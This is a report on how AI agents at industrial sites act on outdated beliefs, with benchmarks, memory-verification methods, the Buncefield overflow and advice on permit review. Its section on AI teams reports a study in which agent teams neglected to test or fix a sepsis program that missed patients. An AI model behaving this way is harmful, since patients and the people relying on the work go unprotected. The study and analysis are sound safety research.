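| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 17.5 | 7.3 | not stated |

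The last column suggests that GPT-5 often failed the timed tasks because it was too slow. At a terminal, conditions may change while a model spends several minutes reasoning about a valve, so an answer that would have been right at the start may be out of date. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) converts the amount of text a model generates into simulated time, so that a slow server doesn't count against the model.

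These models are from 2025, and current ones are much stronger. Gaia2's adaptability tasks are also easier than the terminal in one respect, because the user can tell the agent what to watch for. The fitter's request includes no such warning.

Newer tests differ in how much they help agents learn about changes. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) starts an agent with an outdated fact and corrects the fact when the agent first uses it. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) changes the environment between tasks without announcing it, so the agent can find out only from what its tools return.

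In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), hidden rules change while the agent explores, and every model scored below 70%. Removing the changes raised average performance by 6.2%, while giving the agents extra evidence raised it by 9.4%. So the changes explain only part of the difficulty, and the agents also did too little to find out how their environment worked.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks they could already do, but changed each task so that one assumption behind the successful method, such as where a tool was, no longer held. The tasks were still solvable, but the agents did substantially worse. Training on altered tasks improved their results on both new alterations and the original tasks.

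### An agent that returns to a shared job

An agent may also miss changes because it was paused. Suppose the maintenance agent is paused at 22:00 and resumes at 07:00. If the software restores all its notes, the agent will again treat P-101 as isolated, but clearing them would also erase the still-accurate warning that the lock hasp is broken.

Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, designed software to sort the notes at that point. It works roughly like this:

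1. When the agent leaves, the software saves what the agent knew about the shared work.
2. When the agent returns, the software adds the changes recorded during its absence and removes notes that they explicitly replace.
3. A model looks for changes that might undermine a remaining note without mentioning it, and a second check decides whether each one does.
4. The software drops notes that lack a source, don't apply to the task or go beyond what the agent may see.
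5. It gives the agent enough of the remaining notes to cover its unfinished duties. If it can't, it clears the agent's memory or blocks its return.

In one test with the model Qwen3.5 122B, four agents changed the shared work while a fifth was away. The changes made the absent agent's notes stale in half the cases and left them valid in the rest.

| Method | Valid information kept | Stale information rejected | Correct answers |
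|---|---|---|---|
| Restore everything | 50% | 50% | 95.1% |
| Clear everything | 0% | 100% | 96.4% |
| TRACE | 96.0% | 98.8% | 94.3% |

TRACE sorted the notes far better, but the agent answered slightly more questions correctly with no notes. The questions evidently didn't depend much on the notes, so this test provides little evidence about whether better sorting leads to better work.

STALE's knock-on scenarios, in which news about one fact undermines another, provide stronger evidence. TRACE scored 52% on these with the same model, compared with 30% for the best alternative in the main comparison, but it used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the methods with lower token use. In a smaller comparison, CUPMem, which updates its notes as news arrives, scored 81% to TRACE's 59% but used four times as many tokens as TRACE. TRACE had no consistent advantage on explicit reports that a fact had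 changed.

In that smaller comparison, TRACE's score also fell from 73% after the shorter absences to 43% after the longer ones. An agent that has been away from the terminal all night should therefore recheck critical equipment, however well the software sorts its notes. TRACE works only from recorded changes, so it couldn't correct the note about P-101 if the electricians had written nothing down.

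### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Even if every agent hears about a change, none of them may check whether their separate jobs are safe together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The main task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

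With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one point with Sonnet 4.6 and five with Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's results on one task therefore don't predict how a team of its agents will do on another.

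The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program or discover that it missed patients. When they discovered this, they were less likely to try to fix it. The gap averaged 24 points across all five models, and fell to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

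That is good evidence of the cause, but not proof. The language model that labelled the behaviour from transcripts already knew how each run had turned out, although it had to quote evidence for every label. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Group chat partly helped the two newest models on the sepsis task. Neither telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety nor having agents review one another's work closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. This brought the teams back to about the single agents' level in nearly every case.

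The study is only indirect evidence about a shared picture, meaning the beliefs about current conditions that a team acts on. Nothing changed while the agents worked, and the gap measures how they traded safety against cost, not how many of their facts were out of date. Still, any of the agents could have run the finished program and seen how many patients it missed. Similarly, a team at the terminal could have the latest entry for every breaker and valve, but no agent might compare the morning's permits with one another. A fairer test for the terminal would be to change a fact halfway through a job and record whether any agent noticed that two tasks now conflicted.

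Until somebody runs that test, it seems sensible to name one agent to compare all the live permits whenever one of them changes. It should be able to put any permit on hold but not issue one, and the shift supervisor should remain the area authority. Its instructions also need to require it to compare the jobs with each other. The Wacker employee who signed both permits knew about both crews, but the review covered only one job at a time.

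## Detecting a change that nobody reported

An agent that compares all the live permits can detect only changes that somebody has recorded. If the electricians told nobody that P-101's power was back on, no version number would go up and the permits would still agree with one another, so at seven only the breaker would show the change.

Four methods can catch a change like this, or at least stop the assistant from relying on its old note.

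| Method | What it needs | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | The time somebody observed the fact, and a maximum age | Marks the belief "unknown" when it reaches that age | Any change before the expiry |
| Withdrawal of dependent beliefs | News of one changed fact, and links showing which beliefs rest on it | Withdraws every belief along the links | A change that produces no news, or a link nobody recorded |
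| Premise check | A list of the facts behind a plan, and a way to read each one | Reads them again just before the action | A fact missing from the list, or a faulty reading |
| Comparison of readings | Two or more readings that a physical rule connects | Raises an alarm when they don't fit together | A change that leaves the readings consistent |

### Expiry times

An expiry time needs no connection to the equipment, so it works even for a hand valve with no sensor. But age is a poor guide to whether a note is still true. Suppose a breaker changes state at random moments, on average once every eight hours. The chance p that it has changed at least once since somebody looked at it is

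p = 1 − exp(−age/8)

where age is in hours and exp is the exponential function. After two hours, p is already 22%. To keep it below 1%, notes would have to expire after less than five minutes, and somebody would have to look at the breaker about 300 times a day.

Ren and Zhang tested expiry times of two, three and four sessions for notes in their simulated phone, payment and music apps. Each of 49 tasks came up in ten successive sessions. The software first changed unrelated data, and later changed the data that determined the right answer. The timing varied by task.

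| Policy | Success after relevant changes | Success over all ten sessions | Model calls per session after unrelated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every note | 12.0% | 60.6% | 2.97 |
| Expire at two sessions | 69.6% | 81.2% | 7.05 |
| Expire at three sessions | 70.1% | 82.2% | 5.57 |
| Expire at four sessions | 65.8% | 80.0% | 4.87 |
| Recheck the facts behind the note | 89.1% | 90.8% | 0.94 |

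With the shortest expiry time, the agent redid a lot of work when its notes were still good, yet it missed changes that fell within the two-session window. The version that rechecked facts did better on every measure. Rechecking accounts for only part of its saving in model calls, though, because this version could also replay a stored series of actions without calling the model.

Expiry is still useful as a fallback. If the assistant can't read the position of a hand valve, a time limit at least prevents it from relying on last month's note.

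### Withdrawing everything that rested on a belief

When a fact changes, conclusions drawn from it may no longer hold. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026, *PACMI*) built software that follows these consequences through an agent's memory. They trace the idea to truth maintenance systems, programs from the 1970s that recorded the reasons for each belief and withdrew it when those reasons no longer held.

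PACMI stores memories as a network. One kind of link means that a memory supports another, and a second kind means that a decision used it. When new evidence arrives, the software works as follows:

1. A language model compares the evidence with the stored memories and classifies each relation, for example as a duplicate, an update or a contradiction.
2. The software marks a memory that the evidence has replaced as "superseded".
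3. It follows the links outwards. A memory that the old fact supported becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used such a memory becomes "historical only".
4. Everything it doesn't reach stays "active".

At the terminal, the note "P-101 isolated" supports the conclusion that the casing is safe to open, and the draft permit relies on that conclusion. News that the power was back on would change the status of the note, the conclusion and the draft permit. The software keeps the old text, so the assistant could still tell an investigator what it had believed at midnight.

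Keeping the text and changing its status seems the right approach. *PACMI* compares it with a system that rewrote memories in place, which correctly answered only 42% of questions about the past because it had erased the answers. But the status also has to affect what the model reads. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* recommends retiring superseded facts, giving them less weight or marking them as inactive.

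Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each: one about the current state, one worded as if the old state still held, and one about the past. PACMI answered 99% correctly (3 errors), and the best alternative answered 90% correctly (29 errors). The whole difference came from the questions worded as if the old state still held.

Most of that gain came from checking whether a question assumes a superseded fact, not from following links. When a question does, PACMI gives the model both the old and the current value. Without this step, errors on the 100 questions that assumed the old state rose from 3 to 50. Switching off the spread of withdrawals along the links raised total errors only from 3 to 11, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case had only six memories, and the model could usually see the new evidence anyway. Following links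 might matter more in a plant's memory, which could hold thousands of notes, but this test can't show that.

The test also relied on three conditions that people running a plant can't rely on: people supplied all the links, each case contained one piece of new evidence, and the chain of consequences always had two steps. Somebody at the terminal would have to record that the permit depends on the breaker, or a model would have to infer it.

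Too many links would also cause trouble, because PACMI could withdraw notes that are still true. The note "new seal is in the store" belongs to the same job as the isolation, but it stays true when the power comes back on. The benchmark had no memories that were linked to a changed fact but still valid, so it couldn't show whether PACMI withdraws too much.

None of this helps with P-101 if the electricians tell nobody, because the software has no report to act on. Withdrawal is better seen as the step after detection. Once an expiry, a check or an odd reading gives reason to doubt the isolation, the links show which plans to stop.

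### Checking the facts behind a plan

A premise check can find an unreported change because it is made against the equipment itself, or a live record of it, but only if someone or something has chosen the right facts to check.

Agents do not reliably choose to check for unreported changes. Phukan and colleagues asked agents to recommend people for future events when an obvious candidate had recently died. In 13 of 15 configurations, the agent had never searched for whether the person was still alive in more than 75% of the failures. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 ran no search for 58.5% of these requests. At high effort, it ran searches for 97.5% of them and did better than every other model.

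Accuracy fell less when the candidate had left an official post, by a median of 15 points at high effort compared with 27.5 for deaths. The researchers think models are more likely to check in these cases because officeholders change routinely. By the same reasoning, an agent might check a tank level, which is expected to change, but not an isolation that is supposed to stay in place until the job is done.

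A safer design fixes the list of facts when the agent first reaches its conclusion. Ren and Zhang call such a list a derivation certificate. It works like this:

1. The agent solves a task, for example by finding which payment account belongs to a friend's phone number.
2. The software stores the answer with a certificate, which contains the facts that led to it and a read-only query for fetching each fact again.
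3. Before the next use, the software checks that the stored answer follows from the stored facts. This catches some corrupted notes without any queries.
4. It runs the queries and compares the results with the stored values.
5. If they all match, the agent may reuse the answer. If any differs, the agent solves the task afresh.

In the main version, steps three and four don't use a language model, so they take little compute and don't depend on the agent remembering to recheck its beliefs. A certificate for "P-101's casing is safe to open" would list the breaker's position, the fitter's lock, the two valves and the pressure in the casing. At seven, the breaker query would return "closed" instead of the "open" listed on the certificate, and the software would hold the permit.

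The system itself should hold the permit rather than leave that to the assistant, because Chao and colleagues found that a model can recognise that a memory is outdated and still not apply the new fact.

### The StaleWorld test

Ren and Zhang built StaleWorld to test certificates against silent changes and measure the damage those changes cause. It has 787 tasks in simulated apps for music, payments, phone, email, notes and files. In each task, the agent must either find an answer, such as the most-played song, or take an action, such as paying the person with a certain phone number.

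An agent attempted each task six times, in separate sessions, and kept its memory between them. The researchers ran every task in two copies of the simulated world. They left one copy unchanged and edited the other's database after the third session so that the right answer or target changed. The agent saw the same instructions in both and received no notice of the edit.

This pairing separates the effect of the change from other effects, such as practice. With ordinary retrieval memory, the agent's success rate in the changed world fell from 78.4% in the first three sessions to 18.4% in the last three, a drop of 60.0 points. In the stable world, the same agent improved from 78.6% to 83.4%, a rise of 4.8 points. The change therefore lowered its success rate by 64.8 points compared with what it would probably have achieved otherwise.

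The table gives results for the last three sessions. Success rates cover the 700 tasks for which the researchers had written certificate rules. The last column counts actions on the wrong person or item in 849 attempts at action tasks.

| Method | Success, stable world | Success, changed world | Wrong-target actions, changed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% | 1 |
| Ordinary retrieval memory | 83.4% | 18.4% | 143 |
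| Certificates, core version | 80.7% | 70.6% | 1 |
| Reference version with perfect detection of changes | 80.7% | 71.9% | 1 |

With certificates, the agent kept most of the benefit of memory in the stable world, and in the changed world it did slightly better than an agent without memory. It also used about a quarter less per successful task than the agent without memory, on the researchers' combined measure of model use and queries. The certificates rejected all 537 notes that the change had made invalid. In a separate test with 3,271 checks after unrelated changes, they rejected no valid notes.

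Most of the remaining failures were unrelated to stale notes. Once the software had rejected a note, the agent had to solve the task again, and it often ran out of its 15 allowed model calls.

When the researchers removed the live check and let the agent trust each note until a session failed, its success rate in the first session after the change was 8.0%, compared with 65.7% with the check.

### What a certificate can miss

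Rankings are the clearest weakness. To certify that a song is the most played in a library, the core version stores the list of songs and the play counts of the top three. If the song in fortieth place jumps to first and nobody adds or removes a song, every stored value still matches, so the software accepts the old answer. Ren and Zhang set up 18 such cases, and the certificates detected none of them. A version that read the whole list detected all 18, but it needed an average of 27.6 queries instead of 8.8.

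A terminal could easily have the same problem. Suppose the assistant notes at ten that tank 12 is the fullest and is safely below the limit, and concludes that no tank is close to overflowing. A certificate that rechecked only the three fullest tanks would miss a half-empty tank filling quickly from another pipeline. Reading every level is worth the extra queries, because a terminal has a few dozen tanks at most and an overflow can be disastrous.

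Checking all the facts behind an answer sometimes takes as much work as computing it again. For example, the total stock of petrol depends on every tank, so a full check of yesterday's total saves no work. But rejecting a note whenever anything in the database has changed is too strict. In a simplified simulation, that policy wrongly suspended 41.3% of the valid notes about rankings.

The certificates also depended on rules prepared in advance. The core version had none for the other 87 tasks, so the agent solved those from scratch each time. After the change, it succeeded in 55.2% of attempts at them, the same as with no memory. In another version, a language model wrote the checking program. This version produced usable certificates for 54 of the 87 tasks, and when the data changed, it rejected 34 of 37 invalid ones. The other three had left out a relevant fact.

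The largest difference between StaleWorld and a plant is that StaleWorld is entirely software. When the researchers reassigned a phone number, they changed the database itself, so a query returned the current number. When an electrician closes P-101's breaker, the database may still list it as "locked out". A certificate that queried the maintenance records at seven would find the same entry as at ten and pass. To catch the change, the query has to reach a sensor on the breaker, or a person has to check it. The sensor also has to report the equipment's position rather than the last command sent to it, which was all the valve light at Three Mile Island showed.

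### The gauge that stopped at Buncefield

A premise check can miss a change even when it reads a sensor on the equipment. A stuck gauge keeps giving the same value, so a certificate that compares the new reading with the stored one will pass every time.

Tank 912 at Buncefield, which could hold 6 million litres, had been filling with petrol since 18:50 on the night of the explosion, according to the COMAH Competent Authority. At 03:05 the gauge reading on the control room screen stopped rising, although the tank continued to fill. All three high-level alarms used the same gauge, so none could sound, and the separate high-level switch did not work either. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof.

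A volume balance could have revealed the fault long before then. It is a simple piece of bookkeeping:

change in the tank's contents = petrol in − petrol out

The inflow was 550 cubic metres an hour until shortly before the explosion, when it rose to 900. If it had been steady at 550 from when the gauge stopped until then, and no petrol was leaving the tank, the mismatch would have grown by 550 cubic metres every hour.

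| Time | Petrol added since 03:05 | Rise shown by the gauge |
|---|---|---|
| 03:15 | 92 m³ | None |
| 04:05 | 550 m³ | None |
| 05:37 | 1,393 m³ | None |

By the time the tank overflowed, the missing volume was almost a quarter of its capacity. If the software had allowed a mismatch of 50 cubic metres for measurement error, it would have raised an alarm after five and a half minutes, at about 03:10, leaving nearly two and a half hours to stop the flow.

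The official figures for the spill fit this rate fairly well. Between 05:37 and the explosion just after 06:01, a flow of 550 cubic metres an hour would have delivered 220 cubic metres. According to the report, more than 250 escaped. A rise in the flow to 900 cubic metres an hour about five minutes before the explosion would account for the other 30.

The calculation works less well for the whole night. At 550 cubic metres an hour from 18:50, the tank would have received about 5,930 cubic metres by 05:37, so it would have had to start almost empty. It may have, but flow rates on that pipeline varied, so the flow could also have been lower earlier. Or tankers could have been drawing petrol from the tank, since tanks could feed the loading bays while filling from a pipeline. A balance therefore needs a measured outflow too, because a motionless gauge would have been correct if 550 cubic metres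 an hour had been going out to tankers.

The supervisors couldn't have done this calculation reliably that night. Their control room had no independent display of whether the pipeline was running or how fast, and poor handovers had added to the confusion about the pipelines. The COMAH Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level didn't match the filling data.

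The staff knew the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and they didn't always log the fault. Each repair made the reading look normal again, and nobody established why the gauge kept sticking.

The same bookkeeping could detect a change in the plant as well as a broken gauge. If the terminal's pipeline is still delivering, but the level in tank 12 stops rising and the level in tank 14 starts rising at the same rate, the night crew has probably diverted the delivery. The assistant's software could then mark the note "tank 12 is filling" as doubtful and ask the operator.

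Comparison detects a change only while the change affects something the site measures, so it wouldn't have worked as well for P-101. The motor drew current during the rotation test, which contradicted its "isolated" status. After the test, the motor was stopped, and a current meter reads zero on a stopped motor whether or not the power is connected.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking everything before every action would take too long, and some checks require a person to walk across the site. Ren and Zhang compare the costs of trusting a note, checking it and ignoring it. Let p be the chance that the note is out of date, L the loss from acting on it if it is, V the cost of a check, R the cost of reusing the note, and S the cost of working out the answer from scratch. For now, assume the check is always right.

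| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Trust the note | R + pL |
| Check it, and solve afresh if it has changed | V + (1 − p)R + pS |
| Solve afresh without checking | S |

Checking is cheaper than trusting when V + (1 − p)R + pS is less than R + pL. Subtracting R from both sides and collecting the terms in p gives

V < p(L + R − S)

The right-hand side is what a check saves on average. If the belief has changed, the agent avoids the loss L and the R it would have spent reusing a bad note, but it then spends S on getting a new answer.

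This example uses a fact that changes every eight hours on average, as in the earlier formula, with V = 1, R = 1 and S = 10. If a mistake would cost 1,000, checking is worthwhile once p exceeds 1/991, which happens when the note is about 29 seconds old. If a mistake would cost only 20, p has to exceed 1/11, which takes about 46 minutes. If it would cost 5, checking is never worthwhile, because a fresh answer costs more than the mistake.

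Checking takes less effort than solving afresh only while V < (1 − p)(S − R). With these values, the upper limit is about 17.6 hours. After that, the note is so likely to be wrong that the agent should skip the check and start again.

At the terminal, acting on an outdated tank level might send a tanker to the wrong queue or, worse, a delivery to a tank without enough room. The assistant could plan the queue from a level it read half an hour ago, but it should read the level again before diverting a delivery, however recently it last did so.

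Nobody should use this rule to decide whether a fitter tests the isolation before opening a pump, because that would require putting a price on the fitter's life, and the test is quick. The 29 seconds do show why a check at the permit desk isn't enough for dangerous work. If the fitter takes twenty minutes to collect tools and reach the pump, the desk check will be much too old, so somebody has to repeat it at the pump.

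Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, make a similar argument using a delivery address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably use the address unchecked for routine documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable. The stored address is the same in both cases, so a score based only on its age or source could not distinguish them.

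They add that a check has value only if its result could change what the agent does. If every permit for P-101 will require a lock and a trial start anyway, querying the breaker database can't remove that step. The query may still be worth doing, because if it showed that the power was on, the terminal would know to send an electrician along with the fitter.

Their software, AMV-Guard, chooses checks on this basis. In a test with 640 simulated cases, its checks cost 33.9% less than those of a fixed policy with the same information. Neither let a harmful action through, but AMV-Guard stopped more than half of the proposed actions. A policy that ran every check cost more than either and had a harmful-action rate of 23.7%, probably because some facts had no check available and some checks gave wrong results. The software therefore also needs a rule for when to refuse an action.

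When time is short, the agent has to choose which notes to check. *ERRAND* (2026) treats each recheck as an errand that takes the agent away from its tasks. The agent's confidence in a stored belief drifts back over time towards a starting estimate, and that confidence resets when the agent happens to observe the fact during other work. An operator similarly glances at P-102's valves when passing the pump on the way to a tank. The agent makes a special trip only if the expected benefit per action is high enough compared with its other uses of time.

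### When nobody knows how often things change

The figures above assume that the fact changes once every eight hours on average. An error in that average hardly matters when a mistake would cause a very large loss. Even if the fact changed only once every eight days, checking would be worthwhile after about 12 minutes with a loss of 1,000, and most notes at a terminal are older than that. The average matters more when the loss is small. With a loss of 20, raising the average from eight hours to eight days would lengthen the wait before checking is worthwhile from 46 minutes to about 18 hours.

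A site can estimate the rate from its own records, but the estimate will probably be too low. If an operator finds a breaker open at 22:00 and again at 06:00, somebody may still have closed and reopened it in between. A record that shows no changes doesn't prove much either. A fact that changes once every 80 hours on average still has a 5% chance of not changing in 240 hours.

The formula also assumes that a change is equally likely at any moment. This is wrong for an isolation, which tends to end soon after the work does. The terminal could use different rates for different stages of a job. While a motor test is due, for example, it might assume one change every half hour, and a loss of 20 would then justify a check after about three minutes. The assistant would have to know about the test, which is a good reason to put planned changes in the handover record.

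If the terminal has no useful estimate of the rate, it can calculate the waiting time from the fastest rate that seems plausible. This will lead to some unnecessary checks, but each one adds to the record the site can later use to estimate the rate.

### When the instrument may be wrong

A check that can give a wrong result is worth less than the rule suggests. Suppose P-101's note is nine hours old at seven o'clock. With one change every eight hours on average, the chance that the breaker has changed is about 68%. A sensor that is right 95% of the time now reports "open". To find the chance that the power is on anyway, divide the probability of a false "open" by the probability of any "open":

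(0.675 × 0.05) / (0.325 × 0.95 + 0.675 × 0.05) ≈ 0.10

So even after a reassuring reading from a fairly good sensor, there is still about one chance in ten that the motor is live.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* proves that an unreliable check can be useful only within a range of stakes. Suppose that refusing to act costs 10, a check costs 1 and a correct action costs nothing. With the sensor above, the cheapest choices are:

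- to act without checking if a mistake would cost less than about 12;
- to check first if it would cost between about 12 and 72;
- to refuse without checking if it would cost more than about 72.

In the last case, the agent would have to refuse regardless of what this sensor reported, so reading it would be a waste. If the sensor were perfect and the costs were the same, checking would remain worthwhile no matter how large the loss.

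Adding a second sensor helps if the two fail for different reasons. If each is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent and both report "open", the chance that the power is on falls from 10% with one sensor to about 0.6%. But if they share a cable or a power supply, one fault could make both wrong, and the chance could stay close to 10%. Buncefield's three alarms added no protection against a stuck gauge because they all relied on that gauge.

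The terminal should therefore record how each instrument can fail, as well as its latest reading. A gauge that has stuck 14 times in just over three months needs repair, and until it is fixed the software shouldn't let any action depend on it alone. For P-101, a trial start is a better second check than another query to the breaker's sensor, because it tests the motor directly.

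## AI in handover and permit systems today, and how safeguards fail in use

A trial start protects the fitter only if somebody does it every time. Crews already skip some permit checks. At PEMEX Deer Park, somebody ticked the box for a review of conflicting work, but nobody filled in the review form. Companies are now adding AI to permit systems.

### What companies use

HSE scientists Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected 247 examples of AI use in British industry for *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*. The examples came from HSE staff and from an anonymous survey that ran from August to November 2024. The most common specific use, at 25% of the examples, was writing health and safety documents such as risk assessments and procedures. Because the survey reached people mainly through LinkedIn and they chose what to report, this figure is weak evidence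 of how many companies use AI this way.

One respondent used GPT-4 to write safety documents, reported accuracy above 90% and planned to extend AI to permits within three years. For now, the respondent kept the model away from high-risk operations and said managers "rigorously analysed" every document. The entry lists no method of assurance, so it's unclear what the 90% measures. Opening P-101 would count as high-risk work at most sites, so the same rule would stop the terminal's assistant from drafting the permit.

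Chambers and colleagues also found AI that warns workers not to operate pipelines under maintenance, and language models that help with hazard and operability studies (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team goes through a plant asking what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or reversed. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) calls for better prompts, field-specific training and stronger reasoning to make these studies more reliable.

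The Norwegian oil company Equinor values the benefits of AI in its industrial processes at more than $330 million since 2020 (Equinor, 2026). It mainly uses "traditional" machine learning on operational data, although employees can also use chatbots and agents. *AI in maintenance management in Equinor*, a presentation by Landstad and Knutsen, outlines where Equinor thinks AI could also fit, such as in planning work orders, finding risks that coincide and helping workers document jobs in the field, but it does not show which of these tools are running.

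Equinor also tested an AI assistant for the control room in a simulator with real operators, and dropped it after finding its decisions insufficiently reliable. *AI on human terms*, an article from Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, quotes Jan Tore Ludvigsen, Equinor's head of organisational safety and human factors, about the test. Ludvigsen gives no error rate, and newer models might do better. But the test is better evidence than a vendor demonstration because it involved the people who would have used the assistant.

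The available descriptions of AI shift-log summaries come from vendors. Oracle's *Generate Shift Summary for the Production Supervisor* describes a tool that is off by default and works best when operators enter notes as events happen. iFactory's *Digital shift logbook trends 2026* claims AI can turn a 15-minute spoken briefing into a three-minute review with "zero information loss".

That promise isn't credible, because a three-minute summary has to leave something out and can't include what the operators never logged. At Texas City, even a perfect summary of the log entry "Brought in some raff to unit" wouldn't have told the day shift which equipment was full. The outgoing operator can also answer questions, which a summary can't. A site could test a product by scoring its summaries against a log written by experts, as Plocher and colleagues did with operators' logs.

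Agents that follow up reports and actions are at an earlier stage. *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety* (Shah, 2026) describes agents that link reports, inspections and change requests, and advises companies to start with one defined task, an accountable owner and a limited pilot. In a case study in *Safety System Complexity* (Parham, 2026), language models compared piping drawings, equipment registers, hazard analyses and change records, and flagged discrepancies between them. At the terminal, such a system might notice that P-101's isolation procedure names one breaker while the record of the new motor lists a second circuit, but it couldn't detect a change missing from all the records.

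General figures on AI adoption are weak evidence of its use in permit systems. Occupational Health & Safety's *AI in Workplace Safety Moves Beyond Experimentation* (2026) reports a survey of 1,053 American safety professionals by the National Safety Council and the software vendor Wolters Kluwer Enablon. In the survey, 20% reported extensive use of AI across their safety programmes and 62% reported moderate or limited use, but respondents in either group could work for companies that don't use AI for permits.

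### What regulators ask

Britain has no separate rules for AI in permits. HSE issued a statement on AI in January 2026, according to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The statement relies mainly on the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which applies to any technology because it sets goals and lets employers choose how to meet them. Employers must assess the risks of any AI use that affects health and safety, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE plans new guidance on AI in 2026/27.

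Norway's offshore rules are also technology-neutral. Havtil's Finn Carlsen says safe AI requires good data, logging, and human oversight and control, among other things. Ludvigsen supports human oversight but objects when technology companies claim a product is suitable for safety-critical work as long as a person watches it. That makes the user responsible for catching the product's mistakes, and people are poor at monitoring because they get bored.

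The most detailed official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote it with eight other agencies, from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The advice is voluntary. It warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, and it asks companies to:

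- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop;
- train staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses;
- log the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines;
- set performance limits below which the site returns to non-AI systems;
- send data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access into it.

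Whether an assistant that drafts permits makes safety decisions depends on what the supervisor does with the draft, however the procedure describes the assistant's role. A supervisor who checks the breaker and then signs has made the decision, but if the supervisor signs twenty drafts in ten minutes, the assistant has in effect decided that the isolations are adequate.

The last item in the list, keeping the assistant outside the control network, conflicts somewhat with the need for current information. A premise check works best with a live reading, but the assistant would receive only what the network sends it. If the terminal exports its data every fifteen minutes, a reading could be fifteen minutes old when it arrives. The terminal could instead send each change as it happens, with the time of the original measurement, and leave the final check to the pump controller and the person at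 the pump. This would keep the security benefit, and the final check would not depend on exported data.

CISA also advises companies to consider whether an established tool would do the job before choosing AI. Ordinary software can compare a permit's power-supply entry with the latest breaker record, so the language model can write the draft without also having to check it.

### How checks decay

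A half-empty form used to be a warning that nobody had done the work. A language model can fill in every field with sensible wording in seconds, so a complete form is no longer much evidence that anybody looked at the plant. The terminal can restore some of that evidence by requiring a few entries the model can't supply, such as a photograph of the padlock on the breaker or a scan of its label.

A survey by the vendor Tradesafe suggests that companies use AI-generated safety documents without a proper check. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports that only 23% of the safety professionals surveyed said such documents were independently reviewed before use. Of the workers surveyed, 36% had seen AI-generated safety documents with faults such as outdated requirements or missing steps, and 20% had seen an adverse outcome associated with an error in one.

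These figures are self-reported, and a worker may not know whether a person or an AI wrote a document. People also write outdated procedures, so the 36% doesn't show that AI writes worse ones. The figure on reviews is more worrying, because an independent review is an ordinary precaution that doesn't depend on how good the model is.

It is hard to keep checking carefully when the checks almost never find an error. Suppose 1% of the assistant's draft permits contain an error. A supervisor who caught every error would have only about a 5% chance of finding none in 300 drafts (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If a supervisor has approved 300 drafts without a correction, then probably either the error rate is lower than assumed or the supervisor has stopped checking the drafts properly.

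The terminal could measure how often supervisors catch errors by planting known errors in some drafts, telling supervisors that it does this, and having the software block those drafts from reaching a job. If a supervisor caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of the catch rate would be 60%, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The terminal would still learn more from this rough estimate than from a column of signatures.

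A more accurate assistant can make the result worse if people check its work less. In this invented comparison, the terminal switches from permits drafted by people to permits drafted by AI.

| Who drafts the permits | Drafts with an error, per 1,000 | Errors the supervisor catches | Errors that reach the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| AI, with the same care in checking | 20 | 80% | 4 |
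| AI, with less care in checking | 20 | 30% | 14 |

In this example, the supervisor must still catch at least half the errors for the change to do no harm. A terminal that measured only draft quality would record an improvement in both AI rows.

The controllers that Prinzo and colleagues studied left most wrong numbers in readbacks uncorrected, perhaps partly because their workload was heavy. The terminal should therefore limit how many drafts one supervisor has to review. Shah also recommends keeping reviewers' workloads manageable and providing evidence with each of the agent's warnings.

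Too many warnings cause a related problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 draft permits rely on a stale isolation. The terminal's software flags nine of them, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only nine of the 59 warnings are genuine, so a supervisor could reasonably start to expect the next one to be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would leave about 14 warnings, nine of them genuine. CISA advises operators to compare false positives with how often true ones occur, because when faults are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false warnings than genuine ones.

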